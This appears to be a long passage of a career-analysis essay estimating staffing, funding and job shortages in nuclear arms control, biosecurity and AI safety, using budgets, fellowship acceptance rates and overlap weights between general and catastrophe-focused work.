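The State Department had two bureaus for this work until it merged them in July 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe* (2025) records that one led negotiations on nuclear arms control and the other tried to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who oversees the new bureau, told the Senate that it pursues talks with other nuclear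 powers but also vets visas, negotiates agreements on civilian nuclear power and helps set export rules for drones. Much of that would continue if nuclear war were impossible, so even an exact headcount of the bureau would overstate the number of people working on nuclear war.

The budget doesn't solve this problem. The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $18.5 million to run the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, but this leaves out most American salaries, which are paid from a central account. The total number of staff under DiNanno would be an even worse measure, because the reorganisation also gave him the bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement. In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, Schwartz and Wier (2025) expected the change to double the number of staff under the under secretary, based on 2024 levels.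 The count for "arms control and international security" could therefore rise sharply in a year when the department was losing arms control experts.

The State Department Office of Inspector General gives a firm number for one small part of the workforce, the US mission to the international organisations in Vienna, where the IAEA has its headquarters. It found 41 authorised posts for directly hired Americans at the mission. Vienna hosts more than 18 such organisations, though, so some of the 41 posts must cover other subjects.

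The losses are just as hard to count. The Dispatch reports that the State Department laid off 1,350 people in July 2025 and that, with earlier departures, it would lose about 3,000 of its 18,000 domestic employees. The department cut some offices completely and spared others, so that one-sixth share can't be applied to arms control. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree*, the department eliminated the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team. A letter from Rep. Garamendi's office (2025) cites reports of lost posts and senior experts in nuclear testing and verification. In The Foreign Service Journal (2025), a retired official writes that key disarmament offices were "wiped out" and that no one is left who knows how to do their work.

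That last claim is probably too strong, since DiNanno was describing continued nuclear diplomacy eight months later. But all three accounts describe the loss of the same kind of expertise, which is close to the main thing this count is meant to measure.

People who know the department disagree about how much harm the merger did. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, cites current and former officials who expected it to reduce the government's capacity, partly because one assistant secretary would replace two. Schwartz and Wier, who both held senior posts in the department, think funding and staffing matter far more than the number of bureaus. They also say the real barrier to progress is Russia's and China's lack of interest in serious negotiations. If they are right, having more American experts would not have been enough to produce a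 treaty.

The department's 2027 request includes 32 new civil service posts, which is the more useful number for an applicant. DiNanno's office would share them with the Bureau of Emerging Threats, the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs and possibly others. Perhaps ten would go to his office, and experienced people who lost their jobs in 2025 could also apply for those.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* notes that no successor was under negotiation. The expiry has given researchers more to do, and Longview, which advises donors and makes grants, now lists arms control after New START among its priorities. Evidence that the expiry created government jobs is harder to find. New talks could quickly create some, but the department would then have good reason to rehire people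 it had let go.

### Institutes, campaigns and research on famine

Outside government, staff lists overcount specialists, as they do in biosecurity. Ploughshares' *Our Grantees* includes the International Crisis Group, which works on all kinds of conflict, and J Street, which received money to support diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme. Lists also miss people. NTI, a Washington nonprofit, worked with two other institutions on a proliferation task force and brought in former senior officials (NTI 2026), who may not appear on any staff list.

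Budgets give a better estimate. Longview puts philanthropic funding for nuclear risk reduction at about $45 million a year worldwide, with less than half going to the work most relevant to catastrophic risk. If one specialist costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including office costs and support staff, $45 million would pay for 180 to 300 people, and half of it for 90 to 150. The cost per person is an assumption, and some of the money goes to travel and conferences, which would lower these numbers.

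Many of the grants behind that total are small. The Prospect Hill Foundation's *2024 Grants* lists $75,000 for the Arms Control Association, $55,000 for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and $35,000 for a project at the Federation of American Scientists. At the costs assumed here, none of these grants would pay for one specialist for a year, so a campaign group has to combine several to fund a single post.

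Research on nuclear winter and famine is probably the smallest area. It depends on climate scientists and crop modellers who may spend most of their time on other questions. In January 2026 a group of funders awarded $491,000 to the University of Wisconsin–Madison to model the effects of nuclear war, enough to fund two or three people for a year. There is no census of these researchers, so the range below is a guess.

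| Group, in full-time equivalents | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 100 | 600 |
| Other governments and international bodies | 50 | 450 |
| Institutes and campaign groups funded by philanthropy | 90 | 300 |
| Institute and university researchers with other funding | 30 | 200 |
| Nuclear winter and food supply | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 280 | 1,600 |

Only the row for philanthropy starts from a published figure. The range for the US government assumes 25 to 150 people in each of the four parts of government that the Arms Control Association names. The range for other governments runs from ten countries with five specialists each to thirty countries with fifteen each. Someone with access to a few internal staff directories could easily show that either guess is wrong.

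### The money after MacArthur

The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on international security since 1984. In early 2021, MacArthur announced that it would make a last set of grants and stop in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. (Longview dates the exit to 2020.) MacArthur estimated that it had been providing about 45% of the philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* puts the last set at 42 grants worth over $30 million.

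Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* describes how the field had lost funders before, when the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations withdrew in the 2000s. Many organisations turned to governments, but that funding shrank too, so grantees had less alternative funding when MacArthur withdrew. Leaders interviewed for Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets* said that, of the fields MacArthur was leaving, nuclear security faced the most acute difficulties because its funding base was so small.

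Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, roughly estimated that the field would be more than $7 million short after MacArthur's final grants, even with Longview as a new funder. At $200,000 a person, that would pay for about 35 jobs. Nobody seems to have published how many people the main institutes laid off or hired, so 35 is only a rough guide to the scale of any losses.

The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly figures from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database associated with a network of foundations called the Peace and Security Funders Group. Nuclear funding rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $27.2 million in 2021. Most of that fall came before MacArthur announced its exit, so the exit can't explain all of it. The 2021 figure may also have been incomplete, because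 the question dates from about 2022 and foundations can be slow to report their grants.

Longview's more recent figure of $45 million is higher than the 2021 figure, but Longview may count different grants, so the two shouldn't be read as a trend. Compared with 2016, $45 million represents no growth in nine or ten years, and a substantial cut after inflation.

Other funders have replaced part of the money. The largest still in the field is the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which reports that its nuclear security programme has awarded more than $160 million over four decades. In April 2025, a group that included Longview and Founders Pledge promised up to $10.2 million, according to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). If the group spends this over two years, it would cover much of the $7 million gap, provided the money is new. Some of it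 may not be, since several members were already funding nuclear work. Longview thinks the field never fully replaced MacArthur's funding.

Longview estimates that the US government budgets about $2.3 billion a year for arms control, safeguards and threat reduction, roughly fifty times all philanthropic funding for the field. This budget pays for much more than specialists' salaries, including work to secure nuclear material, and it faces proposed cuts. Some federal grants also went to outside researchers, but in an April 2025 email, the Arms Control Association warned that the administration was withdrawing them. Some institutes may therefore have lost public and private support within a few years of each other.

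### Openings for a newcomer

Several programmes with "fellow" or "emerging" in their descriptions are not aimed at graduates looking for a first job. RAND's Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program offers up to two places a year, with stipends from $75,000 to $137,000. Applicants must have a doctorate, hold a junior faculty post, or have finished at least three chapters of a dissertation. RAND lists only one fellow for 2026–27.

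The Ploughshares Fund (2022) gave sixteen grants worth $1.04 million and said that 88% of them went to emerging leaders in the nuclear field. The grants funded projects at organisations such as Princeton University and the Carnegie Endowment, and an emerging leader may be well past a first job. Nearly half the money came from MacArthur, which has since left the field. MacArthur's final grants also supported the Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, which suits beginners better because it places recent graduates with peace and security groups in Washington. The NNSA's graduate fellowship takes more people, but its published results don't separate arms control from other national security work.

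There is no count of entry-level jobs in nuclear policy comparable to the job board figures for biosecurity. A rough estimate can start from the 90 to 300 people whom philanthropy supports. If 15% leave each year and employers replace them all, there will be 14 to 45 openings. If 15% to 33% of those suit beginners, that is 2 to 15 jobs a year. Fellowships for recent graduates might add another 5 to 20 places, for a total of roughly 7 to 35. Every rate used here is a guess, and the total excludes government posts, which are especially hard to predict after the cuts of 2025. An estimate in the hundreds would need either a much larger field or much faster turnover.

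Figures for applicants per job are also missing, but the funders' consortium has published figures for grant applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the consortium's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications for 12 awards, or about 41 for each. Most applicants were organisations seeking project money, and the awards may pay people who already have jobs, so this ratio doesn't measure a graduate's odds of getting a job.

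The amounts of money are more informative, because the funders had already set aside the weaker bids. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the consortium awarded $5.4 million from over $68 million in promising proposals. At $200,000 per person per year, the unfunded remainder would have paid for about 300 person-years of specialist work, which is more than all the philanthropic money in the field would buy in a year at that rate. Longview is raising money, so it has a reason to stress the gap. Some of the rejected projects may also have found support elsewhere or overlapped with one another. Even if only a third of the unfunded amount was for good projects that never happened, the field lacked the money for about 100 person-years of useful work that it had the people to do.

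The evidence suggests there are too few paid jobs. This conclusion is fairly firm for American institutes and campaign groups, because experienced people have lost government jobs while funders turn away proposals they like. It is weaker for other countries and for the parts of the American government that keep their staffing secret.

There may still be a shortage of people with an unusual combination of skills. Longview pays to prepare technically trained experts for government roles, which suggests it finds too few such experts. Manning's complaint that the field struggles to recruit and keep young people could also reflect a lack of willing candidates, though short grants and insecure posts would produce the same result. Funded posts that had stayed unfilled for months would be stronger evidence of a shortage.

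## Estimating how far general work reduces catastrophic risk

A health department that can trace measles contacts quickly would also be some help against a pathogen that could kill a tenth of humanity. If ordinary public health work also protects people from the worst events, there may be little point in separating the two groups of workers or their shortages, since a newcomer could reduce catastrophic risk by taking any vacant post.

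Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, holds a similar view. In remarks quoted by 80,000 Hours, he points out that an epidemic of any size fills hospitals and requires drugs, vaccines and tests. Natural catastrophes would also begin as the ordinary outbreaks that epidemiologists routinely track. He doubts that a lasting profession will form around catastrophic biological risk alone, and would rather bring people who care about it into the larger field. Specialists who kept apart could lose credibility with other scientists, and might annoy people who feel that talk of extreme events threatens their work on diseases that are killing patients now.

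Much of the equipment and research used against ordinary outbreaks also helps against catastrophic ones. Surveillance can detect outbreaks of either kind, and a good mask protects against influenza and deadlier pathogens. According to 80,000 Hours, vaccines and treatments that work against many pathogens might also deter an attack, since a state has less reason to build a biological weapon if its targets are likely to be protected. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a 2024 forum post, describes spending on the two kinds of work as hard to separate. Better epidemiological models, genetic databases and sequencing machines help with every kind of outbreak, and some treatments that work against many pathogens come from research on neglected tropical diseases.

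Inglesby makes exceptions for the Biological Weapons Convention, codes of conduct for scientists and rules for research that could help an attacker, which are not part of daily public health. These exceptions matter a good deal if the worst dangers come from people. Lewis guesses that the chance of a human-made GCBR this century is around 1% or more, and that the natural risk is lower. Someone who thinks the natural risk is higher than the human-made one should value general work more than Lewis does.

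### Where ordinary defences could fail

Routine surveillance could miss an engineered infection that spread without symptoms. Vaccines could also fail, since the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme allegedly produced pathogens that escaped them and resisted several drugs. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the best defences against human-made pandemics to come from physics and engineering, because an attacker may be able to use biology to get around any biological countermeasure.

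Esvelt also argues, in a paper quoted in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, that making and distributing vaccines would take months at best, if anyone could develop them at all. He adds that even the best-prepared countries lack protective equipment for most key workers.

One physical defence is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask that typically filters out 99% of incoming particles. 80,000 Hours reports that these masks cost less than $50 and can last more than ten years in storage. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, estimate that keeping enough for the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year. Masks would do little against a pathogen that destroyed crops, but their protection doesn't depend on predicting which germ an attacker will choose.

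Respirators also stop influenza, so Esvelt's argument leaves plenty of overlap between ordinary and worst-case defences, but it changes which kinds of general job matter. According to 80,000 Hours, the jobs that would get respirators made and distributed mostly need engineering or management skills. Filling every epidemiology vacancy in health departments would not add masks to a stockpile. Epidemiologists would still be useful in an engineered pandemic, for instance in working out where it was spreading and who needed masks first, but the response would also depend on factories and warehouses.

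### The overlap weight

The overlap weight puts a number on this. It is the value of a general job for reducing catastrophic risk, as a fraction of the value of a catastrophe-focused job:

overlap weight = catastrophic risk reduced by the general job ÷ catastrophic risk reduced by the catastrophe-focused job

At a weight of 0.1, ten years in the general job reduce catastrophic risk as much as one year in the focused job. The diabetes epidemiologist might have a weight of 0.01, mostly because her department could move her onto a pandemic. Someone who runs a state's surveillance of respiratory disease might have a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. These numbers are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured the weight for any job. A weight could exceed 1 if the general job were unusually useful against catastrophes or the focused organisation achieved very little.

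A low weight doesn't settle which job to take, because the general post may be much harder to fill. For someone who could get either job, the general one reduces more catastrophic risk if:

overlap weight × (1 − replaceability of the general job) > 1 − replaceability of the focused job

Suppose a county has struggled to recruit, and the replaceability of its post, meaning the chance that someone as good would take it, is only 20%. A nonprofit has a strong second candidate, so the replaceability of its post is 90%. The county's general job is then better at any overlap weight above 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125. If the county also has a good second candidate, and the replaceability of its post is 80%, the weight must exceed 0.5. The case for general work therefore needs both a decent overlap weight and a post that is hard to fill, and a need gap provides neither.

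### Lewis's three options

Lewis approaches the same problem by asking how someone should add to the large effort that already exists. He pictures that effort as a set of arrows. Each arrow's length represents the investment in one kind of work, and its direction shows how closely that work is aimed at reducing GCBRs. Most arrows point roughly toward that goal, but few point exactly at it.

One option is to add to the general effort without choosing where. Lewis calls this "buying the index", after the funds that invest in the whole market instead of picking companies. An epidemiologist who takes whichever post is vacant is doing this, and some of the benefit extends to the worst cases.

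Another option is to steer existing work towards catastrophic risk. People can help the programmes that matter most for global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), adapt others, or persuade colleagues to give worst cases more weight when they allocate money. For example, an official could get a city's wastewater programme to look for unknown pathogens as well as influenza.

The remaining option is to work on GCBRs separately, on projects that have little in common with what the biosecurity community already does. The early research on the dangers of mirror life is probably an example.

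Lewis prefers either kind of targeted work to the index because he thinks people can identify what matters most for GCBRs and so "beat the index". He argues that existing experts give too little weight to humanity's long-term future, so a person who gives it more will choose differently. He doesn't think these experts are incompetent or have missed easy gains in vaccine research or arms control. Readers who don't share his view of the long-term future have less reason to expect to beat the index, although Lewis notes that rare, very large attacks could also account for most of the risk to people alive today.

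He ranks steering above separate work because biosecurity already has established sciences, institutions and budgets to build on. A small change to a large programme can move a lot of resources. An official who redirected 1% of a $3 billion annual budget would move $30 million a year, enough to pay for 150 jobs at $200,000 each. Lewis also expects general and catastrophe-focused workers to benefit from each other's work.

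Ordinary biosecurity has many supporters, so a proposal to expand it may win money that a proposal about civilisational collapse would not. With an overlap weight of 0.1, a general programme would have to be ten times as easy to expand as a focused one to do as much good against catastrophes. That is a large difference, but it might be realistic just after a pandemic, when governments are willing to spend.

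Lewis's ranking also explains his advice on jobs. He thinks a vaccinologist who cares about the long-term future is "reasonably replaceable" by another competent vaccinologist, since both would develop much the same vaccine. Someone with the same concern who allocates science budgets is harder to replace, because the next candidate would probably fund different things. The shortage in that job is of people with particular priorities, which a technical qualification doesn't supply.

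This argument depends on another competent vaccinologist being available. In a specialty where funded posts stay empty for a year, the vaccinologist may be the harder of the two to replace. Also, few beginners allocate science budgets, so the best of Lewis's options is mainly open to people in mid-career.

Answering Lewis with a very high overlap weight raises a different problem. If most biosecurity work does nearly as much against catastrophes as specialist work would, then a very large workforce is already reducing GCBRs. Lewis accepts that the problem would then look less neglected, more like climate change or global health. The general shortage would matter more for catastrophic risk, but adding one person would make less difference than the career argument suggests.

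### How much money goes to the worst cases

Lewis puts US biosecurity spending in 2019 at around $3 billion. 80,000 Hours now puts US biodefence spending at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. The two 2019 figures can both be right, because they count different things.

Lewis added together two items from a breakdown of the US health security budget, $1.6 billion for biosecurity and $1.6 billion for pandemic preparedness. The full $14 billion budget also covered chemical and nuclear threats and more general preparedness. He left out a category for preparedness against many hazards, although he thought part of it was probably relevant.

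80,000 Hours doesn't cite a source next to its $17 billion figure, but the figure probably comes from the Council on Strategic Risks' *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), to which it refers readers for the latest US analysis. Regan (2023), in *Introducing CSR's new Biodefense Budget Breakdown*, describes the tool as covering total biodefence investment in the federal budget, which includes the Department of Defense and the health agencies.

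80,000 Hours also cites a global estimate of about $130 billion, which almost certainly comes from *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*. Its author assumed that governments spend roughly 1% of their public health budgets on biosecurity, or about $100 billion, and added private spending to reach $130 billion. A reader then noticed that the author had mistaken a five-year US budget request of $88.2 billion for one year's spending. The author corrected the US figure to $24.3 billion for 2023 but did not change the world total, describing the government share as an upper bound that could be twice the true amount. Because of this, and because the whole project took no more than 40 hours, $130 billion is better read as a rough ceiling.

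Lewis's quality-adjusted $1 billion a year for reducing GCBRs is different in kind. In the terms used here, the adjustment means multiplying the money for each programme by its overlap weight and adding up the results. A $100 million programme with a weight of 0.1 would contribute $10 million. Dividing his $1 billion by each of the other totals gives a very rough average weight:

| Total | What it counts | Lewis's $1 billion as a share |
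|---|---|---|
| $3.2 billion | US biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, 2019 | 31% |
| $14 billion | All US health security, 2019 | 7% |
| $17 billion | US biodefence, 2019 | 6% |
| $130 billion | World spending on preventing and limiting outbreaks, 2024 estimate | 0.8% |

These shares are only illustrative. Lewis's $1 billion may include spending outside the United States, which would make the first three shares too high, and some of it pays for work that already focuses on catastrophes. Still, the average falls from almost a third to under a hundredth as the boundary widens to include more spending. Two people could therefore agree about every programme but disagree about whether "biosecurity money" does much to prevent catastrophes, because they count different spending. Founders Pledge estimates that less than 2% of government health security spending is relevant to preventing catastrophic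 events, which is near the low end of this range.

Older American budgets have the same problem. Sell and Watson (2013) put civilian biodefence for the 2014 fiscal year at $6.69 billion, of which 88% was for programmes that also had other goals. Only $835 million was strictly for biodefence, so including shared programmes multiplied the total by eight. Strict biodefence also differs from catastrophe-focused work, since much of it may prepare for attacks on the scale of the anthrax letters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports an analysis in which only 2% of more than $36 billion went towards preventing other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons.

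General spending may now be moving closer to what specialists want. ASPR (2026), the US agency responsible for emergency medical supplies, estimates that about 65% of the money needed over five years for drugs, vaccines and similar products is for emerging diseases or products that work against several threats. If Congress provided this money, the average overlap weight would rise. But the plan only estimates need, and ASPR says funding for the national stockpile has not kept up with costs. The plan's second-largest item, after pandemic influenza, is drugs against resistant microbes, and Lewis does not consider such microbes a plausible GCBR.

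An average is also a poor guide for an applicant, who needs the weight for the vacant post. In a department of twenty people with an average weight of 0.05, everyone might contribute a little, or one person's work might matter as much as a specialist's while the work of the other nineteen makes no difference.

### Reactors, inspections and warheads

The case for general capacity is weaker in the nuclear field. An epidemiologist can be moved onto a pandemic, but a reactor operator can't help stop a nuclear war once a crisis begins, so the overlap weight of the operator's job is close to zero. After a war, the most important general workers would probably be those who grow, store and transport food, and nuclear staffing figures don't include them.

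Safeguards inspectors do work that is much closer to catastrophe-focused work. If they make it harder for a government to build a bomb in secret, fewer countries will have nuclear weapons and fewer conflicts can turn nuclear. But climate modellers usually study wars between countries that already have nuclear weapons, such as the United States and Russia, and inspecting a civilian fuel plant elsewhere does little to restrain those arsenals. A weight between 0.3 and 1 seems reasonable for an inspector compared with a specialist in arms control between the existing nuclear powers. Someone who thinks the next nuclear war is most likely to involve a new nuclear state would choose a higher weight.

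People disagree about whether warhead maintenance has a positive overlap weight. Supporters of nuclear deterrence argue that reliable warheads discourage an attack, and maintenance also reduces the chance of an accidental detonation. Critics reply that keeping large arsenals in working order makes any eventual war worse, and that producing new weapons encourages rivals to do the same. If the critics are right about a particular job, its overlap weight is negative, so filling the vacancy increases the risk and a shortage is no reason to apply. The weight may differ between jobs at the same laboratory, since a safety engineer's work is easier to defend on both views than work that helps expand production.

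### Starting in general work and moving later

A low overlap weight matters less if the general job leads to a focused one. In 2020, Lewis suggested that indirect work was perhaps the best "holding pattern" for people who wanted to reduce GCBRs, because there were few direct openings. He hoped the specialist field would grow within a few years and eventually have room for dozens of suitable people.

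His list of indirect routes is more selective than the advice to "start in public health". In rough order of importance, he lists the US government, the scientific community (especially synthetic biology), international organisations, universities and civil society, other governments, and public health and medicine, which he puts last because the training takes a long time and seniority there may be less useful than elsewhere. The federal cuts of 2025 have probably made the US government route harder, but they don't make a county health department a better place to start.

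The value of this plan depends more on the chance of moving to focused work than on the overlap weight. For example, a 40-year career might begin with five years in a general job with an overlap weight of 0.05. With a 20% chance of moving to focused work for the remaining 35 years, the plan is worth about 8.7 years of focused work on average. With a 2% chance, it is worth about 2.7 years, not much more than the 2 years from staying in the general job throughout.

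There seems to be no published figure for how many people start in general work intending to move into work on catastrophic risk and then do so. Staff backgrounds are somewhat encouraging. The three members of the Future of Humanity Institute's biology team had studied international relations, mathematics, and medicine and public health. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and biodefence staff at George Mason University had first degrees in subjects ranging from biology to art history. But this evidence omits people who planned to enter the field and never did. It also covers what people studied, which may have little to do with their first jobs.

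Lewis has the impression that people with technical backgrounds move into policy much more often than the reverse. If so, a beginner considering both should probably learn the technical skills first. The young entrant said that biosecurity employers favour microbiologists and former congressional aides. This suggests that some kinds of general experience are in demand, though not necessarily five years of restaurant inspections.

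The specialist field is small, which limits how many people can move into it. If 1% of state epidemiologists applied each year, the 57 applicants would be nearly enough to fill the 64 openings in the earlier illustration for existential biological risk. They would also compete with people from laboratories, the armed forces and government.

An applicant can get some idea of her chances by asking where the last few people in the post went next. Her interests may also change. Lewis warns that people need focus to avoid drifting into "laudable work which is less important" for GCBRs, and there is plenty of laudable work in a health department. Staying may be a good outcome for someone who enjoys the work and helps people, though it isn't the outcome the plan was meant to produce.

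### If the extreme risks are very small

Some people doubt that the worst biological events are likely enough to guide a career. For a sceptical view, 80,000 Hours refers readers to a series of posts by the philosopher David Thorstad on extreme risks from engineered pandemics. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential biological catastrophe by 2120 at 3%. Fodor, in a critical review of the book, put it at 0.0002%, 15,000 times lower.

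Lewis outlines the main sceptical arguments himself. Experts who study a danger for a living have an interest in warning about it. History contains very few outbreaks on the scale of the Black Death, and modern medicine has probably made a repeat less likely. Bioterrorism kills almost nobody in a typical year, far fewer than seasonal influenza, and a pathogen that kills millions is much harder to produce than to describe. Lewis answers some of these arguments, mainly by saying that we can learn little from a reassuring record of natural outbreaks about technology that didn't exist until recently. But he accepts that the evidence on both sides is weak.

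This disagreement greatly affects the estimated value of a catastrophe-focused job. If there is a 1% chance by 2100 of an event that kills 10% of humanity, the expected toll is about 8 million deaths (slightly more than the recorded toll of COVID-19), or around 110,000 a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected toll is about 1,100 a year. The benefit of treating tuberculosis or preventing diabetes is the same in both cases. A convinced sceptic would therefore not object to a general job because its overlap weight is 0.01, since they place very little value on the catastrophe-focused job used for comparison. For them, the general shortage is the one that matters, and a health department's diabetes vacancy counts in full.

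Sceptics can still have good reasons to work on ordinary pandemics. The World Bank estimated that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year on joint human and animal health programmes would reduce the likelihood of pandemics by 20% and give an economic return of 14% to 49%. Lewis thinks this estimate is optimistic, and calculates that the benefits of a 10% reduction would only just cover the costs.

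Lewis points out that the dispute about probabilities matters little where both sides would recommend the same work. Respirators and better surveillance are good candidates. The two sides would disagree more about a job on antibiotic resistance, which a sceptic could rank near the top but Lewis would not count as GCBR work. They would also disagree more about a job on mirror life, because that job has no value if the danger isn't real.

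## Comparing the fields with AI safety on the same measures

The career argument contrasts the many applicants waiting for jobs in AI safety with a shortage of staff in other fields. A fair comparison measures how many people each field employs, how many more it is thought to need, how many of its jobs a beginner could get, and how many people apply for those jobs.

### How many people work on AI safety

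A count finished in September 2025 found about 1,100 FTEs in AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. About 620 were at 68 active organisations doing technical research, and about 490 were at 45 working on policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler found organisations through web searches, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety.

Some of the entries are clearly wrong. Apart Research is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10, but someone there counted about 18. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25, but a member thought perhaps only a quarter of them worked on risks from very advanced AI. A bigger problem is that the list leaves out many academics and company researchers who do safety work in places that don't describe themselves as AI safety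 organisations, so the total is more likely to be too low than too high.

The 2025 count is also a year old. Technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year, and if the whole field kept that pace, it would now have about 1,300 people. It may have grown faster. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that more than 200 people have taken part in its AI safety fellowship since early 2025 and that over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work on safety full-time. If 150 to 200 fellows have finished, at least 50 to 70 of them joined. The 2025 count included only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic.

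This count uses a looser definition than the one Bakerlee used for existential biological risk. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, and 30 at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which deal largely with AI's present effects on society. Much of that work would continue even if AI were guaranteed never to cause a catastrophe.

### How hard it is to get in

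MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on competition for places. MATS is a research fellowship that matches people who want to work on AI safety with established researchers. It received 2,203 applications for summer 2026. An automated screen removed people who clearly fell short of the minimum, leaving 1,991. Automated scoring of skills and experience then cut the pool to 804, who applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 people, and 126 of them received offers, which is 5.7% of all applicants, or about 17 applicants per offer.

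The other 63, one for every two people with an offer, went on a waiting list. A mentor had already judged each of them worth ranking, so if a fellow had turned down her place, somebody fairly good would probably have taken it.

Other full-time fellowships report acceptance rates of around 3% to 3.5%. Anthropic doesn't publish how many people apply to its programme. It doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or previous machine learning experience, so the number could be very large.

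Programmes for people at an earlier stage are less selective. SPAR, which offers part-time research projects online, accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. People who apply to more projects may also be keener or better prepared, so the extra applications probably don't explain the whole difference.

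Acceptance rates also understate the chances of someone who applies to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same five programmes, each with 50 places. Each programme accepts 5% of applicants, but if nobody takes two places, a quarter of them get in somewhere.

A fellowship is still only a few months of training. There seems to be no published count of entry-level jobs in AI safety, but the field's size allows a rough estimate. If 1,100 jobs grow by 21% in a year and employers replace another 15% of staff, there will be about 400 openings. On the biosecurity job board, 15% of posts were explicitly open to entry-level applicants and about half asked for less than five years' experience. If the same shares applied to AI safety, about 60 of the 400 openings would be explicitly open to entry-level applicants and about 200 would ask for less than five years' experience.

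By one spring estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish an AI safety research fellowship in 2026. Some will return to a degree or start a second fellowship, but even if only half looked for a job in the field, there would be at least two of them for every opening at any level, before counting applicants who had never done a fellowship. About 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 reportedly went on to work in AI safety. That rate can't hold for every fellowship unless the field is growing much faster than the 2025 count implied.

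Employers in AI safety also complain of shortages. They struggle to find experienced researchers who can supervise juniors, and senior operations staff who understand the field. Some generalist posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom the employer would hire. Xue and Larson found the same mix of shortage and surplus among engineers. Step 1 of the career argument is therefore correct for juniors, but it doesn't describe the market for experienced staff.

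AI safety has more people to teach beginners than biosecurity. MATS's *Summer 2026* announces 100 mentors for 120 fellows, while Bakerlee counted only 160 full-time specialists in existential biological risk worldwide. A junior who wants supervision may find it more easily in AI safety, even though the field is crowded.

### AI safety jobs and other AI jobs

Statistics about demand for AI workers are as misleading about AI safety as the figure of 375,000 nuclear workers is about arms control. By 2025 OpenAI had about 3,000 employees. The count of AI safety staff included 15 of them in technical safety and 10 in governance, less than 1% of the company. Even if the true number was four times as high, OpenAI could hire many more people while adding hardly any safety jobs.

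An employer may use one name for different kinds of work. BusinessToday's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) describes a programme with separate tracks for safety, security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and the performance of machine-learning systems. The last two are for strong engineers who want to train, test and debug large language models. An AI company would need these engineers even if its models could never do serious harm, so most places on those two tracks would fail the test for catastrophe-focused work.

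Anthropic has since opened fellowships for scientists and for scholars in fields such as philosophy and law. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* (2026), the fellows will build tests and training material that help Claude reason about hard problems in their subjects. Their work could eventually help safety researchers too, but its immediate purpose is to make the model more capable. Counting every Anthropic fellow as an AI safety worker would therefore wrongly include them.

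Pay does little to distinguish the two kinds of demand. Anthropic's American fellows received $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months, which is more than the $54,000 a new state epidemiologist typically earns in a year. But safety teams recruit many of the same engineers as the rest of the industry. Arrow's model of linked markets suggests that rising demand for machine-learning engineers will push up pay in AI safety whether or not safety researchers are scarce.

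The overlap weight of a general AI job is also uncertain. Some people in AI safety think that making models more capable brings the danger closer, which would make the weight negative, just as critics of warhead production would give a negative weight to a job making warheads. Others value the experience and contacts a general AI job provides. On either view, a shortage of machine-learning engineers is not evidence that AI safety is short of people.

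### Two verdicts on which field is neglected

80,000 Hours says that AI safety and governance became somewhat less neglected when interest took off in 2023, but are still relatively neglected compared with biosecurity. It bases this on the broad field of public health and biosecurity together, which it describes as larger and better established. It sees some advantage in that, because mature sciences and institutions make progress easier. AI safety has several competing approaches and little agreement about what will work.

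Ajeya Cotra comes to the opposite conclusion, calling biology "a lot more neglected right now". She still thinks AI is much more important overall, and puts the existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%. But she would bet that a number of generalists now working on AI safety and policy should switch to biology. By generalists she means people who are good at operations, writing, conceptual research or generally getting things done.

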